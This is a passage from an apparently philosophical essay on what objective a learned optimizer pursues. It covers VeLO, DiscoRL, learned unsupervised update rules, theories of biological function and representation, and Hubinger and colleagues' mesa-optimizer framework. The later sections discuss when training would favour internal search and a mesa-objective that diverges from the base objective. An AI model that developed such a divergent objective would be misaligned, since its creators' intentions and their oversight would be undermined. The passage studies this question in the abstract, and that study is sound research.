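*Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* reports a similar experiment with a different score. An optimizer meta-trained to produce classifiers robust to Gaussian noise also did better than Adam at other noise levels. When the researchers targeted a broader range of image corruptions, performance improved on only half of the held-out corruption tasks. This result gives no reason to think the optimizer pursues robustness in general, though an optimizer that did might still fail this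 way through lack of skill.

### Adding readings of the validation loss

The general-purpose optimizer in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* could in principle respond to overfitting. Metz and colleagues divided each dataset into four parts. The first supplied the gradients. The second supplied a validation loss every ten steps, which the optimizer's code compared with recent training losses so that a growing gap could reveal overfitting. The researchers used the third part to score the optimizer during meta-training and kept the fourth for final tests.

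When this optimizer trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, it performed about as well as tuned Adam but did not overfit late in the run. This is what one would expect from a rule that pursued validation loss and used the readings as evidence. The readings may not have been responsible, however, as another of the researchers' experiments suggests. They ran the optimizer on a loss with two weights:

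f(x, y) = ½(x − y)²

Every point on the line x = y has zero loss. From (2, 0), ordinary gradient descent goes to (1, 1) and stops. Adam also went to the nearest point on the line, but the learned optimizer pulled the weights towards (0, 0) as well. Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 0) cannot reduce the loss, and because the loss is a fixed formula, there is no held-out data on which smaller weights could do better. The optimizer seems to have learned a general tendency to shrink weights, which often helps networks perform well on new data. That tendency alone might have prevented the overfitting on CIFAR-10.

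Metz and colleagues also used the optimizer to train new learned optimizers. Validation losses were hard to obtain in that setup, so they put the training loss into both inputs. The optimizer did about as well as Adam for the first 10,000 steps and then got worse. It could therefore make progress without validation losses, though this doesn't show that it ignored them in ordinary runs. Even a clear response to them would not establish that it pursued its score, since VeLO took smaller steps in the swapped-loss experiment and its score had nothing to do with validation loss.

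A learned optimizer's tendency to shrink weights affects the network it trains, even though the network's loss function doesn't include it. Metz and colleagues say they have no good way to find out which tendencies of this kind an optimizer has learned. They mention Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that learned optimizers could lead advanced AI systems away from their creators' intentions, but see no immediate danger from the optimizers they trained themselves.

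### A rule with no task loss

Unsupervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data in the hope that its features (the values in its upper layers) will be useful later. The usual methods minimize a substitute loss. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and reconstruct images. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) showed that their autoencoder kept improving on its own objective even as its features became much less useful for classification late in training. They therefore meta-trained an update rule on how useful the features were.

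The rule takes in the network's weights and a batch of unlabelled examples:

φₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ; θ)

At each step, the examples pass forward through the network. Every neuron has a copy of a small update network with shared weights θ. Each copy takes its neuron's activations and a signal from the layer above, and produces a hidden state and a signal for the layer below. The change to each weight depends on the hidden states of the two neurons it connects. The process resembles backpropagation, but the signals do not come from a loss, and the rule receives no gradients.

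To score the network during meta-training, the researchers took a few examples with labels y_a and computed the network's features x_a for them. They fitted a linear classifier v to these features, then tested it on other examples, with features x_b and labels y_b:

v̂ = the v that minimizes ‖y_a − vᵀx_a‖² + λ‖v‖²

score = cosine distance between y_b and v̂ᵀx_b

The meta-loss adds up these scores over the run. After meta-training, the rule runs without the labels or the score.

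Meta-training took about eight days and used small images with their pixels shuffled, so the rule could not depend on the usual arrangement of pixels. The finished rule worked well on unfamiliar image datasets. With ten labelled examples per class, its features were more useful than an autoencoder's and beat supervised training on the labelled examples alone. The networks in meta-training had at most five layers and 512 units per layer, but the rule could also train networks with 11 layers or 10,000 units per layer. It also improved networks that backpropagation has no useful gradient for, because their neurons switch abruptly between two values.

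This rule's target cannot be a task loss or a reading of one, because its runs contain neither. The remaining candidate is the meta-loss. Treating it as the target also gives a useful prediction, that the features the rule produces on a new set of images will probably suit a linear classifier. Of the rules in the table, this one best supports the claim that a rule pursues its meta-loss.

A network's usefulness depends on labels that the rule never receives. Suppose two users train networks on the same pictures of red and blue digits, one to sort them by digit and the other by color. The rule makes the same updates for both, but the same network may score well for one user and badly for the other. At most, the rule could be pursuing usefulness for the kinds of label that were common in meta-training, and it has no input that measures this.

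An experiment with text also favors the more modest description. After 30 hours of meta-training on images alone, the rule could improve a network's features for classifying film reviews by almost 10% over random weights. After 200 hours, it did poorly on the reviews, though its image scores had kept improving. This is easy to explain if image scores merely shaped the rule, because longer meta-training fitted θ more closely to images. To explain it while holding that the rule pursues useful features, we have to add either that the rule became less competent on text or that its target narrowed to images.

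Every learned rule has a meta-loss, even if it has no task loss, but this doesn't make the meta-loss the target of every rule. That conclusion assumes that every learned rule has a target and that the target is always of the same kind, whereas a rule without a task loss may have no target. The meta-loss explains only how θ got its values, as it does for the one-number rule in the first section, which multiplies every gradient by 5/14.

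### A rule that sets its agents' targets

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its network to earn more reward. Its total reward, often with later rewards counting for less, is called the return. Hand-written rules convert rewards into updates, usually by training the agent to predict future reward and using the predictions to judge its actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) replaces these hand-written rules with a neural network called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

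An agent under LPG outputs a probability π for each action and a list of 30 numbers, y, to which the researchers assigned no meaning. LPG processes the agent's recent experience backwards, taking in the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the values of y. For each step, it outputs an adjustment π̂ for the chosen action and a target ŷ for the prediction. The agent's weights then change in this direction:

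Δφ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α ∇KL(y ‖ ŷ)]

The first term makes action a more likely in state s if π̂ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. KL measures how far the prediction is from its target, so the second term trains the agent to output ŷ. Meta-training adjusts LPG to increase the agents' return. Accurate predictions do not directly raise the score, and help only if LPG uses them to compute better values of π̂ later. The score also included terms that discouraged overconfident outputs and very large adjustments.

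Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on simple grid worlds and short decision problems. It beat a standard algorithm on most of these and also had some success on Atari games. When they held an agent's actions fixed and let LPG train only its predictions, some of the 30 numbers became large near rewards, and the large values spread to nearby states. Estimates of future reward behave similarly, although the researchers had not designed LPG to produce them.

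DiscoRL, published in *Nature* and summarized in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea on a much larger scale. The researchers meta-trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games and Disco103 on those games plus two other collections of environments. In tests that included environments outside meta-training, DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. It improved as the researchers added more varied environments. Its predictions captured events moderately far ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices were.

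The agent's network is trained to minimize a loss, the distance between its outputs and targets that DiscoRL sets. If DiscoRL pursued a low loss, it could set every target equal to the agent's current output, which would make the loss zero and stop all learning. DiscoRL is also unlikely to pursue accurate prediction, because it could achieve that by training the agent to predict a constant.

The remaining candidates are the return in the current environment, the reward readings that DiscoRL receives, and the average return over the meta-training environments. The reward readings match the current return unless someone tampers with the rewards. A frozen rule cannot affect the average return, just as it cannot affect VeLO's meta-loss.

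DiscoRL is a better case for pursuit than VeLO in one respect. VeLO receives gradients that already point towards a lower loss, whereas DiscoRL must determine from rewards which actions to encourage, and it trains predictions that help with this. But a hand-written algorithm can do the same. Meta-training alone could also explain why the predictions are useful, because it kept whatever changes to the rule increased the return. So finding those predictions in an agent does not show that the frozen rule compares possible predictions during a run and selects the ones that help.

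### Random games and learning partners

Two papers from November 2026 tested discovered rules in new conditions. One of them, *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), used DiscoRL's method to train a new rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. Half of each reward depended on matching an arbitrary strategy, and half on an arbitrary score for the resulting state. After 224.8 million steps, Gaspard froze the rule and used it to train new agents. They did better than agents trained by the rule's random starting version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. But on those six, the new rule did worse than DQN, a standard hand-written algorithm.

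The new rule raised the average score on Breakout, an Atari game, from 1.4 to 3.5, although Breakout has nothing to do with matching the random strategies. This is evidence against a narrow reading of the meta-loss as the rule's target. The result fits better with the target being the return in the present environment. It also fits with meta-training having given the rule a generally useful way of responding to rewards.

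In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the average of 150 for the random starting version. The rule received rewards throughout those two runs but had not corrected the problem after 4 million steps. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the rule pursues the present return, because an unsuitable learning rate or a network that was too small could also have held the agents back.

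Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used the frozen Disco103 to train an agent alongside a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the pair's return rose by 1.066. To measure the agent's own contribution, the researchers paired the trained agent with the partner's original version, and the return was 0.119 lower than when both were untrained. The improvement therefore came from the partner, or from the two adapting to each other, not from a skill the agent could use with the original partner.

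A rule that pursued the present return would not need to preserve the agent's skill with a former partner. But the result would be the same if Disco103 trained its agent badly while the partner improved. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard multi-agent algorithm in the pair's return and in how much the agent improved with unfamiliar partners. Too little training may therefore explain part of the poor early result.

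Luo and Li also found that Disco103 does not account for how an agent's updates will affect what its partner learns next. A rule that pursued the return over a whole run could benefit from doing so. Disco103 was meta-trained in single-agent environments, where this ability would not have increased the reward, so we would expect it to be absent if those rewards merely shaped the rule. Someone who says that Disco103 pursues the return must add that it is unable to use its influence on the partner's learning.

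## Selection history as what fixes the target

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. A common explanation is that pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, while the sound was a side effect. On the selection-history account, a learned optimizer's target is likewise the effect that led meta-training to give θ its present values.

### Functions as selected effects

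This is the etiological theory of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes it as the usual basis for theories that use a mental state's function to explain what the state is about. An older version of the entry gives the philosopher Larry Wright's 1976 formula, in which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z.

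The formula is too loose because it counts some effects that aren't functions. If a man grips a live electric pole, the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, but that isn't its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander therefore tied functions to selection. Neander defines an organ's function as what earlier organs of its type did that helped their owners reproduce and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that type of organ.

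A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, VeLO could have the function of producing a low loss even though it does badly on very long runs. Functions can also change. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection. On that view, the optimizer that Huang and colleagues scored first on imitating AdamW and later on the task loss ends up with the function of lowering the task loss.

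Natural selection acts on a population of organisms that reproduce, while meta-training repeatedly adjusts a single list of numbers, θ. But many philosophers in this tradition accept that learning can create functions too. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. On this view, the weights persist because of their effects, as organs do.

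VeLO's meta-training repeatedly moved θ towards altered copies of θ that had trained networks to lower final losses. No single copy became the next θ, because each update combined many small changes. But θ has its present values because similar values led to low final losses.

VeLO was selected for a low meta-loss, which averages final losses across many networks. A comparison with hearts suggests that its target is nevertheless a low final loss in the network it is now training. Natural selection favours a trait according to its average effect on reproduction across many animals, but the function of a heart is to pump the blood of the animal it is in, not to raise that average.

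Here, "run score" means the quantity that meta-training measures on a single run. VeLO's run score is the final training loss, and Celo2's is the mean training loss. For the unsupervised rule in the previous section, it is how useful the network's features are to a simple classifier. VeLO's scaled gradients leave it without an exact meta-loss, but its function can still be read from its run score because every run had a definite final loss.

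### Selection of and selection for

Selection can spread a property that did not cause it. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a child's toy. The toy contains small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, and has layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Shaking it brings the red balls to the bottom. This is selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only.

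*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) gives general definitions of "selection for" and "selection of." There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whether or not the trait is the cause. An experiment can separate the two. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of muffling some animals' hearts while letting them pump, stopping other hearts from pumping while keeping the sound, and seeing which animals do better.

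The same test applies to VeLO's loss readings. In meta-training, a low final loss usually came with readings near −1, but one can occur without the other. A slow, steady fall in the loss keeps the readings lower than a fast fall that levels off. VeLO's meta-training compared only final losses, so it would have favoured the fast fall if that ended at a lower loss. There was therefore selection for low final losses but only selection of low readings, which correspond to the thumping sound.

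If VeLO helped networks finish with lower losses by taking shorter steps when the readings rose, then training selected for that response. VeLO could then have the function of responding to the readings without having the function of keeping them low, just as an eye has the function of responding to light but not of producing it.

The test is harder to apply to the meta-loss and the task loss. As Artiga points out, Sober's method can't separate being red from being coloured, because nothing can be red without being coloured. Similarly, the average loss can't change while the final loss on every task stays fixed, although the losses on individual tasks can change while the average stays fixed. Suppose that one version of a rule leaves losses of 0.2 and 0.9 on two equally common tasks, and another leaves 0.4 on both. Meta-training selects the second version because its average is 0.4 instead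 of 0.55, even though it does worse on the first task. So there was no selection for doing well on that task in particular.

Lowering the meta-loss should not be counted as VeLO's function, because the argument for doing so would give the same function to every part of every learned optimizer, whatever that part did. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths, whose argument Artiga discusses, made this point about biological traits. A polar bear's coat that was warm but didn't improve fitness would not have spread, while one that improved fitness without being warm would have. This seems to imply that the coat's function is to improve fitness and not to keep the bear warm, but the same argument would give every trait of every organism that one function.

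### What the frog's signal means

Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain what signals in the brain represent. Their standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the frog's habitat such things are often flies, and flies are food. The visual signal that sets off the tongue could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is a small, dark, moving thing. If the frog snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake on either of the first two readings but not on the last.

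Sober's distinction doesn't solve the indeterminacy problem. The frog's ancestors got fed by detecting small dark things, so the detecting and the feeding both helped cause the selection.

The meta-loss corresponds better to the frog's fitness than to food, because food is a property of the fly in front of the frog, whereas the meta-loss is an average over thousands of other runs, not a property of the present one. Food corresponds better to a low final loss on the present network, and flies would then correspond to a loss that is falling now. Small dark things correspond well to the progress signal, because VeLO's readings are also a detectable cue that usually accompanies something more valuable.

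The comparison is also limited because the frog's signal describes its surroundings, while an objective is something to bring about. Learned optimizers that don't receive loss readings also have no obvious counterpart to the small dark thing.

Millikan distinguishes the system that produces a signal from its consumer, the system that uses it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau explains this with monkeys' alarm calls, whose meaning depends on what the monkeys that hear them do. For Millikan, a signal represents whatever had to be the case for its consumer to succeed in the usual way. A frog's prey-catching system succeeded when there was food, so the signal it uses means food.

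The LSTM, which helps set the steps, is the consumer of VeLO's loss readings. A reading near +1 would mean whatever made shorter steps useful in meta-training, which was often that the steps had been too long. Such a reading was false in the swapped-loss experiment, because the validation loss was rising from overfitting. The LSTM used the readings to reach a low final loss, so Millikan's approach would pick low final loss as the objective.

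A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski makes this approach look strange. Imaginary creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red. They climb a hill every morning to look at red things, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state represents an absence of snorf, even if no living kimu has ever met one. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it.

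Feeding VeLO readings of −1 while its loss rose would be a similar trick. If VeLO then behaved as it does when training is going well, someone who thinks it pursues low readings could cite this as evidence, as Pietroski cites the flag. Millikan could call it an error caused by a false signal. On a selection-history account, the behaviour alone can't settle the dispute, because history determines what counts as an error.

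Millikan's critics also object that the theory makes contents too specific. Eating infected flies did not benefit ancestral frogs, so perhaps the signal means "food that is not infected". By the same reasoning, VeLO's target might be "a low final loss in a run of no more than 200,000 steps". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information that distinguishes infected flies from healthy ones. The same reply may apply to VeLO, because its step-count inputs give the fraction of the run completed and not the number of steps. But the LSTM might infer the length of the run from how slowly that fraction rises.

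Neander limits a sensory signal's content to things that the system has been selected to respond to. A frog's visual system can't detect nutrition, so its signal means a small, dark, moving thing. Neander argues that the signal doesn't mean a pattern of light on the retina, because the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

VeLO can respond to the recent trend in the loss, and it does so by responding to the readings. It can't respond to an average over other tasks or to a final loss that hasn't occurred yet. On Neander's theory, then, a reading of −1 means that the current task loss has been falling. This favours the view that VeLO represents the task loss rather than the reading. But the theory covers only sensory states, so it doesn't settle what VeLO is trying to achieve.

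Nicholas Shea defines a system's task functions as outcomes that it produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that selection or learning has stabilized. To represent anything, the system must also produce these outcomes using internal states that carry usable information about its surroundings. VeLO lowers the loss of many kinds of network from many starting points, meta-training stabilized this result, and the LSTM receives information about how the run is going. The outcome that best fits is a low final loss in the present run, since VeLO doesn't produce a low average over all tasks in any single run.

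Manolo Martínez argues that the frog's signal represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark and nutritious tend to go together in the frog's habitat. That kind is the fly, so on this view the signal means a fly. Artiga objects in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that many things we can represent, such as redness, may not be natural kinds of this sort. A training loss doesn't seem to be one either.

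Artiga's own proposal keeps the idea but drops the natural kinds. Millikan's method first identifies a set of properties that helped the consumer succeed, and the signal represents whichever property best explains why the others occur together. In VeLO's runs, low readings and a good run score occurred together because the network's loss fell. VeLO's code computes the readings from the loss, and the run score is the final loss. Neither the readings nor the average over other runs explains the rest as well, so the target under this proposal would be the task loss.

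Other philosophers accept some indeterminacy. Goode and Griffiths think that the right description depends on the science: "fitness-enhancing thing" for population genetics, "fly" for ecology and "moving black dot" for neuroanatomy. Similarly, someone designing meta-training might describe VeLO by its meta-loss, while a user might describe it by the task loss and a researcher studying the LSTM might describe it by the readings. Artiga objects that this makes content depend on the observer's interests, when the theory was supposed to ground it in nature. Karl Bergman defends the milder view that the frog's signal is indeterminate in roughly the way a vague word is.

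That milder view is plausible for VeLO's choice between a loss that is falling now and one that will be low at the end, but it is less plausible as a defence of the meta-loss. Most of the proposals that specify an outcome specify something about the present run, and none requires the average.

### Which kind of learning gives a system a goal

A heart has a function, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Butlin argues that a goal requires a particular kind of learning, and compares two systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, used supervised learning. After each image, the training process supplied the correct label, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN, which learned to play Atari games, used reinforcement learning. It received points but was not told the correct move, and each move affected what appeared on the screen next. To do well, it had to learn moves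 that led to points only later.

On Butlin's view, both systems have functions but only DQN is an agent with a goal. An agent must meet two conditions:

- Through a process that includes learning, it has come to give different outputs for different inputs.
- That process is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and it serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

VeLO is easy to misclassify because two networks are involved, and both are learned. An image classifier that VeLO trains still learns from correct labels, so by this test it has no goal. VeLO's update rule was learned in meta-training, from the results of whole runs. The gradients that VeLO receives during a run are inputs and don't change the update rule's parameters, θ.

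| Training process | Feedback gives the correct output | Outputs affect later inputs | Learning takes this into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | No | Yes | Yes |
| VeLO's meta-training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-training on separate one-step segments | No | Yes | No |
| Start of imitation in Huang and colleagues' method | Yes | No | No |

Each VeLO update moves the network being trained to a new point, which changes the next gradient. In the earlier example of two tasks that began with the same gradient, the first step was useful because the next gradient showed which task it was. Meta-training on the final loss can select for such steps.

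One-step segments hide such delayed benefits, which is also why they bias training towards quick improvement. When an expert makes all the updates and the learned rule is scored on matching them, the training is supervised learning. Butlin holds that a system trained only to copy an agent isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically. On this view, an optimizer that learned only by copying AdamW would have no goal.

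VeLO's place in the table is open to dispute. Butlin says that in reinforcement learning the system stores information about how inputs relate to later feedback and uses it to decide what to change. VeLO's meta-training stored no such information, since it tried altered rules and compared their final losses without recording which update had helped. In favour of counting VeLO, Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, a simple method that doesn't represent where actions lead. For that method, it is enough that the consequences of actions affect the total reward, and the consequences of VeLO's updates affected the final loss. However, Monte Carlo control does record the reward that follows each action in each state.

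It is also unclear whether evolution strategies count as learning. Butlin adopts a learning requirement from the philosopher Fred Dretske, partly to exclude plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. If VeLO's meta-training is more like evolution than learning, this requirement may exclude VeLO too.

If VeLO does qualify as an agent, though, freezing θ would not change that, because Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after training if its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Its goal would be better feedback over an episode, which for VeLO is one training run. Under Butlin's theory, too, the target would therefore be the final loss of the present network.

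### Carrying out an adaptation

The main objection to the selection-history account comes from evolutionary psychology. In the early 1990s, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms execute adaptations and don't strive to maximize fitness. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sweet foods were useful when calories were scarce. People who eat sweets today are acting on that taste, often harming their health, rather than pursuing the benefit that led it to evolve.

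Learned optimizers also keep using responses that no longer help. The general-purpose optimizer from 2020 shrank weights even where this could not help, and VeLO shortened its steps in the swapped-loss experiment although the training loss, which its run score is based on, was still falling. Neither result looks like pursuit of a run score, though an optimizer that pursued one badly might make the same mistakes.

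One reply is that something can have a function without representing it. A heart pumps blood without containing a description of pumping, and its function explains why it is there and when it is defective. On the selection-history account, the same could be true of θ. The fact that VeLO merely carries out fixed responses would then not be an objection, because its function is what those responses were selected for.

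This reply works for functions, but people also have goals, which raise a harder problem. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that someone may want sex and not babies, even if babies were what mattered for fitness. Papineau's theory can partly accommodate this. On this theory, a desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, and a later refinement specifies an immediate effect rather than remote ones such as greater fitness. Sex is a more immediate effect than babies. But other philosophers dispute whether the refinement always gives a single answer.

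The human example also suggests that VeLO could have the goal of keeping the progress signal's readings low, even though Sober's test showed that this is not its function. Selection for one result can produce a system that pursues something else that usually accompanied that result. If VeLO's LSTM did contain a goal, its selection history would make a low final loss a reasonable guess, but not a certain one.

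### A rule with one learned number

The objection is stronger when the rule has almost no internal structure. In the one-weight example from the first section, the rule was SGD with a learning rate, θ, set by meta-training. The weight started at φ = 1 with loss ½aφ², and one update moved it to 1 − aθ. Several selection histories can produce the same θ.

| What meta-training used | What it scored | Resulting θ |
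|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a = 1 and a = 3, equally often | Final loss | 5/14 |
| One task with a = 2.8 | Final loss | 5/14 |
| One task with a = 1 | Distance of the final weight from 9/14 | 5/14 |
| No meta-training; a user picked the number at random | Nothing | 5/14 |

The first row is that example. In the second, the best rate is 1/2.8, or 5/14. In the third, the best final weight is 9/14, so θ must be 1 − 9/14. The score in that row differs from the task loss, which would be lowest at a weight of 0.

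These four rules make identical updates on every network that anyone will ever give them. On the selection-history account, the first two have the function of lowering the final loss, the third has the function of putting the weight at 9/14, and the fourth has no function. Identical things can have different functions, as when one of two identical stones is a paperweight and the other is a doorstop. It is much stranger for identical rules to have different goals, since no difference in their structure or behaviour would correspond to the difference in what they pursued.

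Philosophers know a larger version of this problem as Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance. On the usual selection-history theories, Swampman's brain states represent nothing, although nobody could tell the copy from the original. Some defenders, Butlin among them, accept this kind of result. Dretske compared Swampman to a random duplicate of a car whose "fuel gauge" doesn't move. The gauge isn't broken, because nothing designed it to measure fuel. That may be right about the gauge, but on the same reasoning, whether the one-number rule has a goal would depend entirely on how somebody arrived at 5/14.

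A defender can make the weaker claim that selection history determines which target a rule has if it has one, while something else determines whether the rule has a target at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates what makes a state represent anything from what fixes its content once it does. On the weaker claim, the one-number rule is not a counterexample, since it may have no target. But this claim gives up the idea that having a function is enough to have a goal.

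Butlin's stricter conditions don't clearly exclude the one-number rule either. In the earlier two-direction example, scoring the loss after 1,000 steps favours a much higher constant rate than scoring single steps does, because early steps affect what later steps can achieve. Meta-training that finds the higher rate is sensitive to how updates affect later gradients, and it selects for the result of a whole run.

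A person wrote the formula that multiplies gradients by θ, and meta-training set only θ, whereas VeLO's LSTM had to learn how to use its inputs. One could therefore answer that the rule never learned to respond to gradients. But the formula allows a negative θ, which would make the rule climb, so if meta-training started with a negative θ and raised it above zero, the rule would have learned to go downhill. Anyone who accepts this history and still denies that SGD has acquired a goal needs a further condition, either on what the rule contains or on how it would behave if circumstances changed.

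## Internal representation as what fixes the target

On the representation account, a rule's target is the objective it encodes and uses. Each of the four one-number rules in the previous section contains 5/14 and nothing that encodes a loss, so none of them has a target, regardless of how it got that number. This avoids the strange result that identical rules could have different goals. VeLO is a harder case because its LSTM is large enough to encode more than a single number.

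### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

The best-known version of this account comes from Hubinger and colleagues. Their definition of an optimizer, given in the first section, requires both search and an internally represented objective. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone can't show that it does.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes a system from the process that produced it. A base optimizer, such as gradient descent, searches through possible algorithms, and its base objective is the score it uses to choose between them. If the algorithm it finds is itself an optimizer, that algorithm is a mesa-optimizer. Its mesa-objective is the score it uses to choose between its own outputs, so an algorithm that doesn't search has no mesa-objective.

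These labels can apply at two levels, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Label | With the trained network as the product | With VeLO as the product |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The training loop, including VeLO | Meta-training |
| Base objective | Task loss | Meta-loss |
| Learned algorithm | The trained network | VeLO |
| Mesa-objective | Whatever the trained network searches by, if it searches | Whatever VeLO searches by, if it searches |

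Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on the middle column. They call the level above it meta-optimization and define a meta-optimizer in two ways. In their main text, it is any system whose task is optimization, which would include VeLO. In their glossary, it is a system tasked with producing a base optimizer, which fits meta-training better.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for VeLO's target. In that column, the meta-loss is the base objective. Once θ is frozen, the meta-loss affects VeLO's updates only through the values that meta-training gave θ. The meta-loss would be VeLO's target only if VeLO had also come to encode it.

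The task loss comes from outside VeLO. Hubinger and colleagues point out that information about an objective can enter a system through training or through its inputs, and that the objective might "point to" information the system has taken in instead of containing it all. VeLO could not store the loss function of every network it might train, but it could encode something like "lower whatever loss these gradients come from". Such a pointer might be very small. In SGD, it is just the minus sign in front of the gradient, which directs updates toward lower loss, and it is debatable whether a minus sign represents anything.

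### Meta-learning and the pressure to search

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two forms of meta-learning. In the first, which includes learned optimizers, the outer process explicitly aims to produce something that trains other systems well. In the second, a network learns to do its own learning while its weights stay fixed. They cite two reinforcement-learning projects whose researchers claimed their networks did this, partly because one network could handle very varied environments without retraining. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought research of the second kind was the closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

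Improvement with fixed weights is weak evidence of search. A network that usually repeated whichever action had recently brought the most reward would also improve with experience, without comparing any plans. The evidence is even weaker for VeLO, because the improvement during its run is in the network it trains, which is separate from the learned update rule.

A toy model from the same paper gives some idea of when training would favour internal search. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. Giving the system the ability to do x bits of its own optimization costs f(x), and training divides the remainder among the situations, so each situation gets:

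(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose f(x) = 10x. Each bit of internal search then takes 10/N bits of tuning from each situation and gives one bit back, so search is worthwhile only if N is greater than 10. VeLO's very diverse meta-training tasks and its LSTM's memory both count in favour of search. But Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that search is less useful where programmers have already built optimization into the system. VeLO's training loop supplies a new gradient at every step, so VeLO can adapt to an unfamiliar network without any search of its own.

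### Keeping track of the objective

In what Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization, programmers write the search procedure and training supplies the objective. A commenter in an online discussion of their paper argued that this makes the objective easier to inspect than in a huge LSTM, where it would be hard to tell which weights represented it. The commenter classed learned optimizers like the one Andrychowicz and colleagues built as hard-coded, because the programmers keep track of the objective.

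This is right about the task loss, which anyone can read in the user's code, but it reverses the roles of people and meta-training. People write the loss function, and meta-training supplies part of the algorithm. Knowing the loss function also leaves much of a rule's behaviour unexplained, such as the 2020 optimizer's tendency to shrink weights and the late fall in VeLO's loss.

The commenter's view is therefore a good reason to say that the whole training loop, which includes the loss function, has the task loss as its objective, but it doesn't establish that the frozen rule has an objective.

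### One update at a time

VeLO computes only one update for each weight at each step, and Moudgil and colleagues note that Celo and Celo2 have roughly the same design. VeLO combines the small networks in its stored bank, as *Celo* explains, and never tries them separately to see which does best.

An optimizer that did search might use a line search. Suppose the trained network has one weight, φ = 1, with loss ½φ², so the gradient is 1. The optimizer tries steps of length 0.5, 1 and 2, finds losses of 0.125, 0 and 0.5, and keeps the step of length 1. This meets the search requirement, with the loss function as the standard for comparing steps. VeLO can't do this because it can't evaluate the loss at weights it has not yet reached.

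The LSTM might still compare options internally. It would have to encode several possible step lengths, estimate the result of each and output the best, all in one pass through a layer of 512 units. The architecture doesn't clearly rule this out if there are only a few options, but nobody has reported finding it. VeLO might also experiment over many steps, by lengthening its steps for a while and shortening them if the loss got worse. But each trial would change the network, and VeLO keeps no copy of the old weights to restore.

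Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and move on, and only its final choice matters. A control process can follow only one path, as when a heat-seeking missile adjusts its course in response to its sensors and each adjustment affects which positions it can reach later. Demski admits to having no precise definition of either, and suggests that the difference may lie partly in how one analyses a system.

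VeLO is a controller in this sense, since it gets one path through each training run and its early updates determine where its later ones start. The training loop is closer to selection, because the user usually cares only about the final network. Demski also describes this combination, in which a good search algorithm contains a controller that decides what to try next and whose target is to find the search's target quickly. "Quickly" suits a rule scored on average loss, such as Celo2, but "by the deadline" would be closer for VeLO, because its score didn't depend on how early the loss fell.

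### What researchers have found inside

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, gave the most detailed account of how a learned optimizer works inside. They meta-trained optimizers on four tasks:

- random linear regression problems;
- the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², which has a narrow curved valley;
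- a network with 8,577 weights that separates two crescents of points, known as "two moons";
- an MNIST image classifier with 82,250 weights.

Each optimizer was a recurrent network that updated every weight separately, with that weight's gradient as its only input. Meta-training minimized the average training loss. On all four tasks, the learned optimizers achieved a lower average training loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the researchers had chosen the settings for each of those three from 2,500 random samples.

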